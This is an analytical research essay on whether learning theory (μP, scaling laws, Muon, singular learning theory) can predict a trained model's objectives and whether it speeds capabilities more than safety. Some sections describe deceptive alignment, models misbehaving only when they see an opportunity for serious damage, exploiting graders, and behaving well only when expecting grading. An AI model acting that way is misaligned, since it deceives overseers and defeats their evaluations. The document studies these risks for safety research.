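They therefore expect to help safety mainly through interpretability, whose researchers assume, without a derivation, that features correspond to directions in a network's activations and that a circuit occupies a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. For example, if training tended to spread an objective across the whole network, a search for a compact "goal circuit" would fail, and auditors would want to know that in advance. In an interview with Imbue,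 Simon says that cognition is very difficult to explain from quantum physics alone, but that atomic physics is necessary to explain why neurons fire.

In *Quick Paper Review*, an Alignment Forum post, LawrenceC (2026) objects that learning mechanics does not aim to recover the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone to support audits. This describes the programme's aims fairly. But a developer choosing between two training recipes would want to predict what each tends to produce, which is a different task from auditing one model.

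The argument continued in the comments on another of LawrenceC's posts, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. Dmitry Vaintrob imagined someone before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth, found that no existing tool explained the sun, and wrongly concluded that physics was on the wrong track. LawrenceC replied that physicists at the time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep learning theory has scaling laws but only rudimentary accounts of the mechanism. LawrenceC wants more theory research but thinks learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far that it is uninteresting. After further reading, LawrenceC became slightly more positive, especially about mean-field theory.

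### Boilers and gas laws

Jesse Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes a historical case for theory. Engineers improved the early steam engine by tinkering, without understanding heat. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people, and Parliament set up a select committee. The committee recommended replacing cast iron with wrought iron, fitting safety valves, and running pressure tests. Hoogland compares these to interpretable designs, guardrails, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The committee also asked for research into trends engineers had noticed, such as higher pressures giving better efficiency. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed within decades.

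The analogy is a reason to fund theory early, since thermodynamics took decades to arrive. It also suggests relying on practical precautions in the meantime, because the committee could recommend valves without that theory. The gas laws give only the pressure inside a boiler, but whether the boiler bursts also depends on flaws in its metal. A trained system's objective might be more like those flaws than like the pressure.

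### A number for an objective

There is no agreed order parameter for an objective. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that finding order parameters takes intuition and prior understanding even in physics. The paper avoids the problem by looking for abrupt changes in the whole distribution of a model's outputs. This could alert developers to a change, but not show them whether it involved an objective. Alignment was only a small part of the shift that Arnold and Lörch measured.

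*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a more direct measure. It asks a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fits a utility to each outcome. In the standard form of the model it uses, each utility is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

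where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model chooses A 84 per cent of the time.

The researchers applied this to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. Larger models fitted the formula better, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. The largest models also picked their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

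So an order parameter for values is at least conceivable. But the fitted utilities describe answers to questions, and a model could answer consistently yet act differently during a long task. The grader gap compares what models do after learning different facts about their graders. It comes closer to measuring what drives behaviour, but it covers only one kind of objective.

Asking models about themselves seems not to work, though it would be simpler. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models from three labs get better with scale at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but not at identifying their own tendencies. Training a model on records of its behaviour helped narrowly, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

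### The same statistics with different objectives

Even if we could measure a trained system's objectives well, a theory would have to predict them from quantities that might not determine them. Models with equal loss can behave differently, and two solutions with different objectives can have the same learning coefficient λ.

Below a certain temperature, most of the tiny magnets in a flat sheet point the same way. Theory predicts the size of this majority but not its direction, because up and down are equally likely. A coarse theory of a trained model could similarly be unable to predict whether the model helps its users or pleases them.

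However, a small outside influence can determine which way the magnets point. Suppose the sheet has N magnets, nearly all aligned, and a weak field raises or lowers the energy of each by h (in units of the temperature), depending on its direction. At equilibrium, the odds in favour of the field's direction are e^(2Nh). With 10,000 magnets and h = 0.001, they are about 500 million to one. By analogy, a slight but consistent bias in the training data might decide between two objectives, and a coarse theory might be able to predict which biases matter. But a sheet that already points down can stay down long after the field starts to favour up. If training is like that, the resulting objective also depends on what happened earlier in training.

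A coarse theory can also sometimes identify an algorithm, despite LawrenceC's doubts. In the exchange about the sun, Vaintrob said that mean-field theory reproduces the general algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, and that the neural tangent kernel does not. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew which algorithm to look for, whereas they don't know which objectives to look for in a language model.

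### Failures that wait for an opportunity

Averages are a poor guide to rare failures, as in the earlier example of one token in a million, and they are even less informative about failures that a system chooses. Suppose a model handles a billion requests, 1,000 of which would let it do serious damage, and it misbehaves on one request in a million. At that rate, the expected number of dangerous failures is 0.001 if the model misbehaves at random, but 1,000 if it misbehaves only when it can do serious damage.

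Hoogland gives deceptive alignment as the classic example, in which a model pretends to be aligned and behaves exactly as an aligned model would until it sees an opportunity. An average over training data does not show the difference, because both models produce the same outputs.

But rare failures can have a cause that is also present on ordinary inputs. A model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity probably has to check for one on ordinary inputs too, and this checking might show up in averages over its internal activations. A theory that predicted the model's objective would not need to count failures. Because averages can hide rare failures, strategic behaviour can't be forecast from the loss or a failure rate, but a theory could still use other averages. Nobody has shown that a suitable internal average exists, and a capable model might need only a small circuit for the check,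 which an average could miss.

### Do we need a theory of data?

Most solvable models replace real data with Gaussian noise, but the content of an objective presumably comes from real data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment methods also work by changing the data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* cites the difficulty of connecting sophisticated theory to frontier models as evidence that the missing complexity is in the data.

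A Gaussian model of the data can miss what a reward depends on. Suppose an assistant reviews essays, and its grader rewards honesty. Let q be +1 for a good essay and −1 for a bad one, and let a be +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, so the reward is qa. If half of the essays are good and the assistant initially praises half of all essays at random, the reward is uncorrelated with q and with a. A Gaussian model with the same means and covariances would treat the reward as noise, and any theory built on it would predict that the assistant learns nothing about honesty.

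Even a theory that keeps the relevant structure may not show what that structure represents. A deep linear network learns its strongest mode first, and the equations are the same whether that mode is what helps the user or what pleases the user. Researchers can interpret a mode in this simple network by looking at the inputs and outputs that make it up, but they have no such list for a language model.

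Simon and colleagues answer that learning mechanics includes a theory of data, which they list as an open problem. They hope that what a model learns depends on a small set of statistics that researchers could measure even if they couldn't describe the data as a whole. Cagnetta and colleagues offer a promising case, in which they predicted a scaling exponent from two measured properties of text, but the exponent doesn't describe the content of what a model learns.

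LawrenceC instead replied to the commenter that theorists have known since at least 2016 that data matter. That year, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can also memorise random labels. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, one of their image classifiers reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on training images with random labels. A theory that ignores the labels therefore cannot explain why such networks generalise from real ones. But the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalise from any data. LawrenceC also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theories that have disappointed.

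The commenter concedes that current ideas about data are too vague to test. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no principled way to derive this from the three loss functions alone. The dependence on data is the most serious limit on existing solvable models. It doesn't rule out a better theory, but that theory will need far more information about the training data than a covariance matrix contains.

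### Like a gas or like cast iron

The same commenter notes that almost any large collection of weakly interacting molecules behaves like a gas, whereas the strength of a piece of metal can depend sensitively on the particular sample. In a brittle material such as cast iron, the stress needed to break a piece falls roughly as 1/√a, where a is the length of its worst crack. If the worst crack in one piece is four times as long as in another, the first piece is about half as strong, even if both have the same composition, size and temperature.

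For objectives, let y be some measure of what a trained model pursues. Let C stand for the large-scale features of its training, such as the mix of data, the reward rule and the size of the model. The starting weights, the order of the examples and the exact choice of documents count as details. The variation in y across many training runs then splits into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | C]) + E[Var(y | C)]

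The first part comes from differences in the large-scale features, and the second from differences between runs that share them. A theory that uses only C can explain at most the first part. If the second part shrinks towards zero as models grow, objectives are universal, like the behaviour of a gas, and a coarse theory could in principle predict them. If it stays large, no coarse theory can predict a particular model's objectives.

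A theory could still be useful if it couldn't predict much about the objective of any one trained system. Engineers can estimate how much strength varies across many castings and set safety margins from that, without knowing the strength of any one casting. Similarly, a theory might predict that one training run in a hundred produces a dangerous objective. Developers would then have to inspect every model, because the theory wouldn't identify which ones were dangerous.

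To tell these cases apart, researchers would extend the seed test from proxy cues to objectives. They would train many models with the same recipe at several sizes, changing only the details, and check whether the spread in y shrinks with size. They would then change one large-scale feature at a time and check whether y changes with it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar design to separate the effects of the random seed, pretraining and fine-tuning on cognitive biases, but it compares only three seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. If one run in a hundred acquires a dangerous objective, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of ten runs will have one, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

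Existing evidence is mixed, and little of it concerns objectives directly. In favour of universality, *Utility Engineering* found that the fitted utilities of different models became more similar with scale, which it tentatively attributes to overlapping pretraining data. If that is the cause, the models may share many documents as well as large-scale statistics, so this result alone cannot show which of the two matters.

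*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a prediction. Alignment training narrows a language model's answers to a few favourites when someone asks it for a random choice. The researchers identified likely favourites in an unaligned base model and used them to predict which answers Tulu 3, a model from a different family, would settle on. Most of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning, and it continued in later stages. The method was unreliable at identifying favourites when there were many possible answers, such as the integers from 1 to 500. A favourite number is also much simpler than an objective, but a coarse theory needs this kind of regularity.

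In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions vary between models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, so details such as the seed may matter most for behaviour that training rarely covers.

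The evidence from subliminal learning is disputed. Cloud and colleagues showed that a "student" model can come to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that loves owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must start from the same weights, and that the effect varies erratically from animal to animal. If so, a preference's effect on the numbers would depend on fine details. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that did not share starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. If this holds up, shared starting weights may strengthen the transfer but are not necessary. Either way, these experiments show how an existing preference spreads, but not which preference training would create.

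### What would connect the theory to objectives

To connect a coarse theory to objectives, researchers first need a measurable definition of an objective that distinguishes pursuing something from merely tending to mention it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) warns that the usual tests of planted traits cannot show whether a student model has acquired its teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of an owl. A better test would block the model's usual route to an outcome and check whether it finds another.

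Researchers can calibrate the measure on models whose objective they planted. A simple case is subliminal learning, where the experimenter chooses the teacher's trait and compares its probability in the student before and after training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well, which a test for the original trait alone can miss. The measure should therefore cover related traits even when the objective is planted.

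The theory then has to make its prediction before training starts. Deep linear networks take longer to learn the intended cue when the proxy rarely fails. A theorist could use such a model to predict what share of a small language model's training examples must separate helping users from pleasing them before it learns to pursue helping. A second team would train models with half and twice that share, using many seeds, and a third team would measure the models' objectives without knowing which share each was trained on.

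The prediction should also beat a simple baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* predicted each model's behaviour from that of other models, a baseline that captures whatever the models have in common. A theory that did no better would add nothing to the observation that models resemble one another.

Success with planted objectives might still not carry over to objectives that form without being planted. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that adding a single vector to the teacher's activations closely reproduces the effect of the prompt that gives the teacher its trait, and that the student learns a similar vector. An objective that develops over a long training run may have a much more complicated form than a single vector.

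## Whether this research speeds up capabilities more than safety

No theory of learning can yet predict what a trained system will pursue, but a few have already helped engineers build stronger models. When safety research helps people build stronger systems, the effect is called capability spillover. If this spillover is large, alignment theorists could speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the development of ways to control them.

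### Judging research by its net effect

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for the side effect of safety research making models more capable. Suppose a researcher wants an image classifier to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. One method improves detection without changing ordinary accuracy, while another improves both. A researcher who measures only detection would miss that the second method also made the model more capable, which may help or harm safety overall. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, so a method that merely follows this trend adds nothing that ordinary progress would not have brought. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to measure effects on both safety and capabilities, and to improve safety relative to capabilities.

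By this standard, adding pictures of cats off their cushion to the training set does very well, because it changes what the classifier does on pictures where the cushion is a misleading cue and barely affects its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Under the same standard, efficiency, scalability and optimization are capability goals. They appear on a checklist that *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) fills in for its own proposals. Much of the practical work from learning theory serves these goals.

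A ratio of safety to capabilities can mislead, though, because a useless paper with no spillover into capabilities has a perfect ratio. Theorems are also hard to score, since their uses may appear years later. The net effect is the right measure, but for theory we mostly have to estimate it from past cases.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

The clearest case is μP, the scaling rule that keeps every layer learning features in wide networks. Engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate for one small image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. It stayed nearly constant under μP, so engineers can tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

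Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested this on translation and language models:

| Target model | Proxy model | Cost of tuning | Result with μP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Five training runs of the target | Median translation score 35.33 | 35.00 when tuning the target directly at the same cost |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one pretraining run | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
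| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7 per cent of pretraining | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

For BERT-large, they tried 256 combinations of settings on the proxy, each using about 1/220 of the compute of a full pretraining run. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

On benchmarks, the GPT-3 model tuned with μP was comparable to one with twice as many parameters. The improvement in performance is uncertain, though, because the rerun with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model trained at higher numerical precision. These problems don't affect the finding that tuning took little compute.

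Microsoft's post *µTransfer* says that OpenAI researchers helped verify the method and that it can accelerate research on enormous networks. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references without citing it in the text, and the code that xAI released for its model Grok contains multipliers that suggest μP. These details hint that both companies used μP but don't confirm it. In the interview with Imbue, Simon says that μP was used a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about scaling up.

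Later tests have had more mixed results. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports recent findings that the transferred settings help mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested μP on models with 10 to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied across sizes by a factor of two under μP and a factor of five under the default scaling, but the default gave a lower loss at every size.

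Copying settings from a small model to a large one, as in *Tensor Programs V*, is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the learned function does. If the function stopped changing just as early, nobody would need to train the large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues describe the best settings as a coarse variable and the function as a fine detail, but they do not explain why the settings stop changing first. A theory of the coarse variable is likely to help capabilities before safety, because engineers can use it immediately, while alignment depends on the function, including its behaviour on rare inputs.

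### Dividing compute between size and data

Scaling laws have probably saved more compute than μP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If we fix this total and minimise the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the best N grows as the compute to the power δ/(α + δ), which is 0.45 with their exponents. With ten times the compute, a developer should use a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law implied a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

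Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took roughly the same compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tasks. It also takes much less compute to run, because it is a quarter of the size.

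This was a large gain in capabilities, but it came from fitting curves to training runs, without using any of the theories that derive the exponents. It is therefore weak evidence that deriving the exponents would have comparable effects.

The skills used in this research are still valuable to AI developers. Simon told Imbue that the large laboratories have "massive science of scaling teams", which study how each hyperparameter should change with the others. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, trained as a physicist. Training more people in this kind of theory could therefore speed up capabilities even if their papers do not.

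### Optimisers from theory

AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each parameter separately. Shampoo instead treats the gradient of a layer as a matrix G and corrects for correlations between its rows and between its columns. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out that if Shampoo used only the current gradient instead of a running average, its step would be

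(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Each of the outer factors cancels half of Σ, so every mode ends up with size 1. If one mode of the gradient is 100 times as strong as another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far along it, while this step moves equally far along both. Muon approximates the same step directly, without storing Shampoo's averages.

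There is a theoretical reason to take such steps. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) treat an optimiser's step as the steepest descent possible within some limit on the step's size. Muon in effect limits how much a layer's output can change for any input of a given length. This is arguably a more sensible limit than AdamW's, because a layer's effect on its inputs matters more than the size of any single weight.

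Researchers disagree about how much Muon saves. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that it needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute for comparable performance, but they had to add weight decay to stop the advantage shrinking in larger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten carefully tuned optimisers and found that the best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

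In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language models, because the reference version of Muon spent over half the time computing its steps. Better engineering may remove that overhead. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon and SOAP, a variant of Shampoo, stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less efficient.

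Developers already use Muon to train large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained with it and cites faster convergence and greater stability as the reasons. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists Zhipu AI's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon.

If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, a method that needs 52 per cent of the compute lets the developer reach each level of loss about five and a half months sooner, and a 1.1-fold speedup does so 25 days sooner. Either is a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in the rate of progress, unless the saving grows with scale.

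### Safety uses so far

There is much less evidence for the safety uses, which so far include tracing a fine-tuned model's answers to its training examples, estimating the rare outputs of random networks, and measuring which traits reinforcement learning favours. These are real results, but there seems to be no public case of a developer changing or stopping a large training run because one of these theories predicted a dangerous objective.

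Some safety work also reuses theory that first served capabilities. One method for estimating a model's uncertainty puts a bell curve around its trained weights. For a large model, choosing the width of the curve can take more compute than any other step. *σTransfer* (2026) uses μP to carry uncertainty estimates over from a small network. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend work on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, because it improves safety without necessarily making the model more accurate. But a well-calibrated model can still pursue the wrong goal.

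Theory can also reveal side effects of a faster optimiser. Dragutinović and colleagues found that networks trained on the same pictures can rely on different cues depending on whether they were trained with Muon or ordinary gradient descent. Developers who switch to Muon for its speed therefore have a reason to test which cues their networks use, and they would not have found that reason by comparing losses.

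### If engineers rarely use the theory

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC reports that deep learning engineers say academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. LawrenceC makes an exception for μP, but adds that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice.

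If this is right, the research has done little to speed up capabilities. But that also weakens the case for its value to safety, since a theory that cannot help engineers choose a learning rate seems unlikely to help them predict what a model will pursue. LawrenceC thinks toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. The toy models led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading laboratory uses in production.

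The engineers' testimony is informal, covers only past work, and may overlook ideas now so standard that nobody thinks of them as theory. A theory good enough to predict objectives from training data would probably predict skills too, and developers would pay a great deal for that. Past theories mostly failed, so their small effect on capabilities is a poor guide to the effect of a successful one.

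### Arguments for doing the research anyway

Better predictions could help developers plan training more safely. In the Imbue interview, Kunin compares a theory of learning to civil engineering, which lets engineers work out when a bridge would fall before they build it. But the best current forecasts are of loss, which leaves out most of what alignment needs. Forecasting dangerous skills would help safety more than forecasting loss more precisely. Kunin also says that predicting scaling exponents in advance would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems".

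Another argument is that developers would find the same efficiency gains by trial and error. This is plausible for μP and for Muon, which drew attention by speeding up the training of small models in public benchmarks. If theorists find a 1.1-fold speedup a year early, developers are about 25 days ahead during that year and then lose that lead. But the argument applies equally to safety results, which matter only if nobody else would have produced them soon. More usefully, Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that because plenty of people already work on general capabilities, safety researchers can leave that work to them and choose problems that would otherwise go unsolved.

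Simon and colleagues also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If Muon really needs only 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, a developer could stay within the limit while using Muon to train a model that would have needed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations with AdamW. A regulator who understood optimisers and scaling laws could adjust the limit accordingly. This is a good reason for governments to employ such experts, but the example also shows that theory can weaken a rule before it helps regulators fix it.

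Imbue says it funds the research partly because an engineering science of deep learning would make AI systems harder to monopolise. Publishing that science openly would also make training cheaper for developers who take fewer precautions. Whether wider access is a benefit depends on whether we worry more about a few companies holding too much power or about many groups being able to build dangerous systems.

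### What to study and what to publish

The choice of subject probably affects the balance more than the choice of mathematical method. The table gives a rough comparison:

| Subject | Help to capabilities | Help to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with width | Cheaper tuning of large models | Uncertainty estimates carried over from small models |
| Scaling laws | Better use of compute | Some warning of when to run safety tests |
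| Optimisers | Less compute for the same loss | Evidence of which cues each optimiser favours |
| Learning with proxy cues | Better results on unusual inputs | Estimates of how many counterexamples training needs |
| Trait selection in reinforcement learning | Less training wasted on exploiting graders | Detection of pressures towards reward-seeking |
| Rare outputs | Little so far | Estimates of failures too rare to sample |

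The last three subjects look best. Work on them still has some spillover into capabilities, because a model that exploits its graders is often less useful to customers, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix the most visible cases. Safety researchers might add more by studying cases that customers would not notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it predicts that it will be graded.

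Whether to publish a result should depend on its effects. Microsoft released μP with free software, so any developer could use it. If a result mainly saves compute, safety researchers could reasonably delay publishing it or not pursue the application at all. But secrecy makes outside checks harder. Later tests of μP and Muon found limits that the original teams had not reported, and safety claims need such checks at least as much. The case for publishing is strongest for tests that reveal a dangerous tendency, because other developers can then check their own models.

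### If AI finishes the theory

AI systems may soon do this research themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI released a linear programming algorithm, found by AI, that solved a major open problem. Sophie Huiberts calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). An internal OpenAI model also refuted the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about estimators, so AI has already contributed to the theory discussed here.

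Models have been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Coin flips would do at least as well about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The labels are expert opinions, so a model may lose points for disagreeing with experts who are wrong.

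A proof checker can confirm a theorem, and a training run can show that a new optimiser lowers the loss, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a theory has identified a model's objective. AI may therefore speed up the parts of this research that help capabilities well before the parts that help alignment. If so, AI would soon make a human theorist's work on efficiency redundant, and most of that work's spillover into capabilities would happen anyway. Theorists would then make better use of their time by defining objectives and designing ways to measure them.

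Simon and colleagues (April 2026) give three replies to the view that AI will understand itself before we do: theory is already useful, AI working alone is unlikely to solve the whole field suddenly, and human oversight will require a theory people can understand. LawrenceC finds this their weakest set of replies, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is now. The claim about AI working alone has also become harder to defend. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that a Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central hypothesis of computer science.

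The point about oversight is stronger. If an AI system presents a theory which implies that its successor is safe, a proof checker can verify the deductions, but people still have to judge whether the theory's assumptions describe the real network and whether its definition of "safe" matches what they intended. They can do that without having invented the theory, as long as they understand it well enough to notice a bad assumption.
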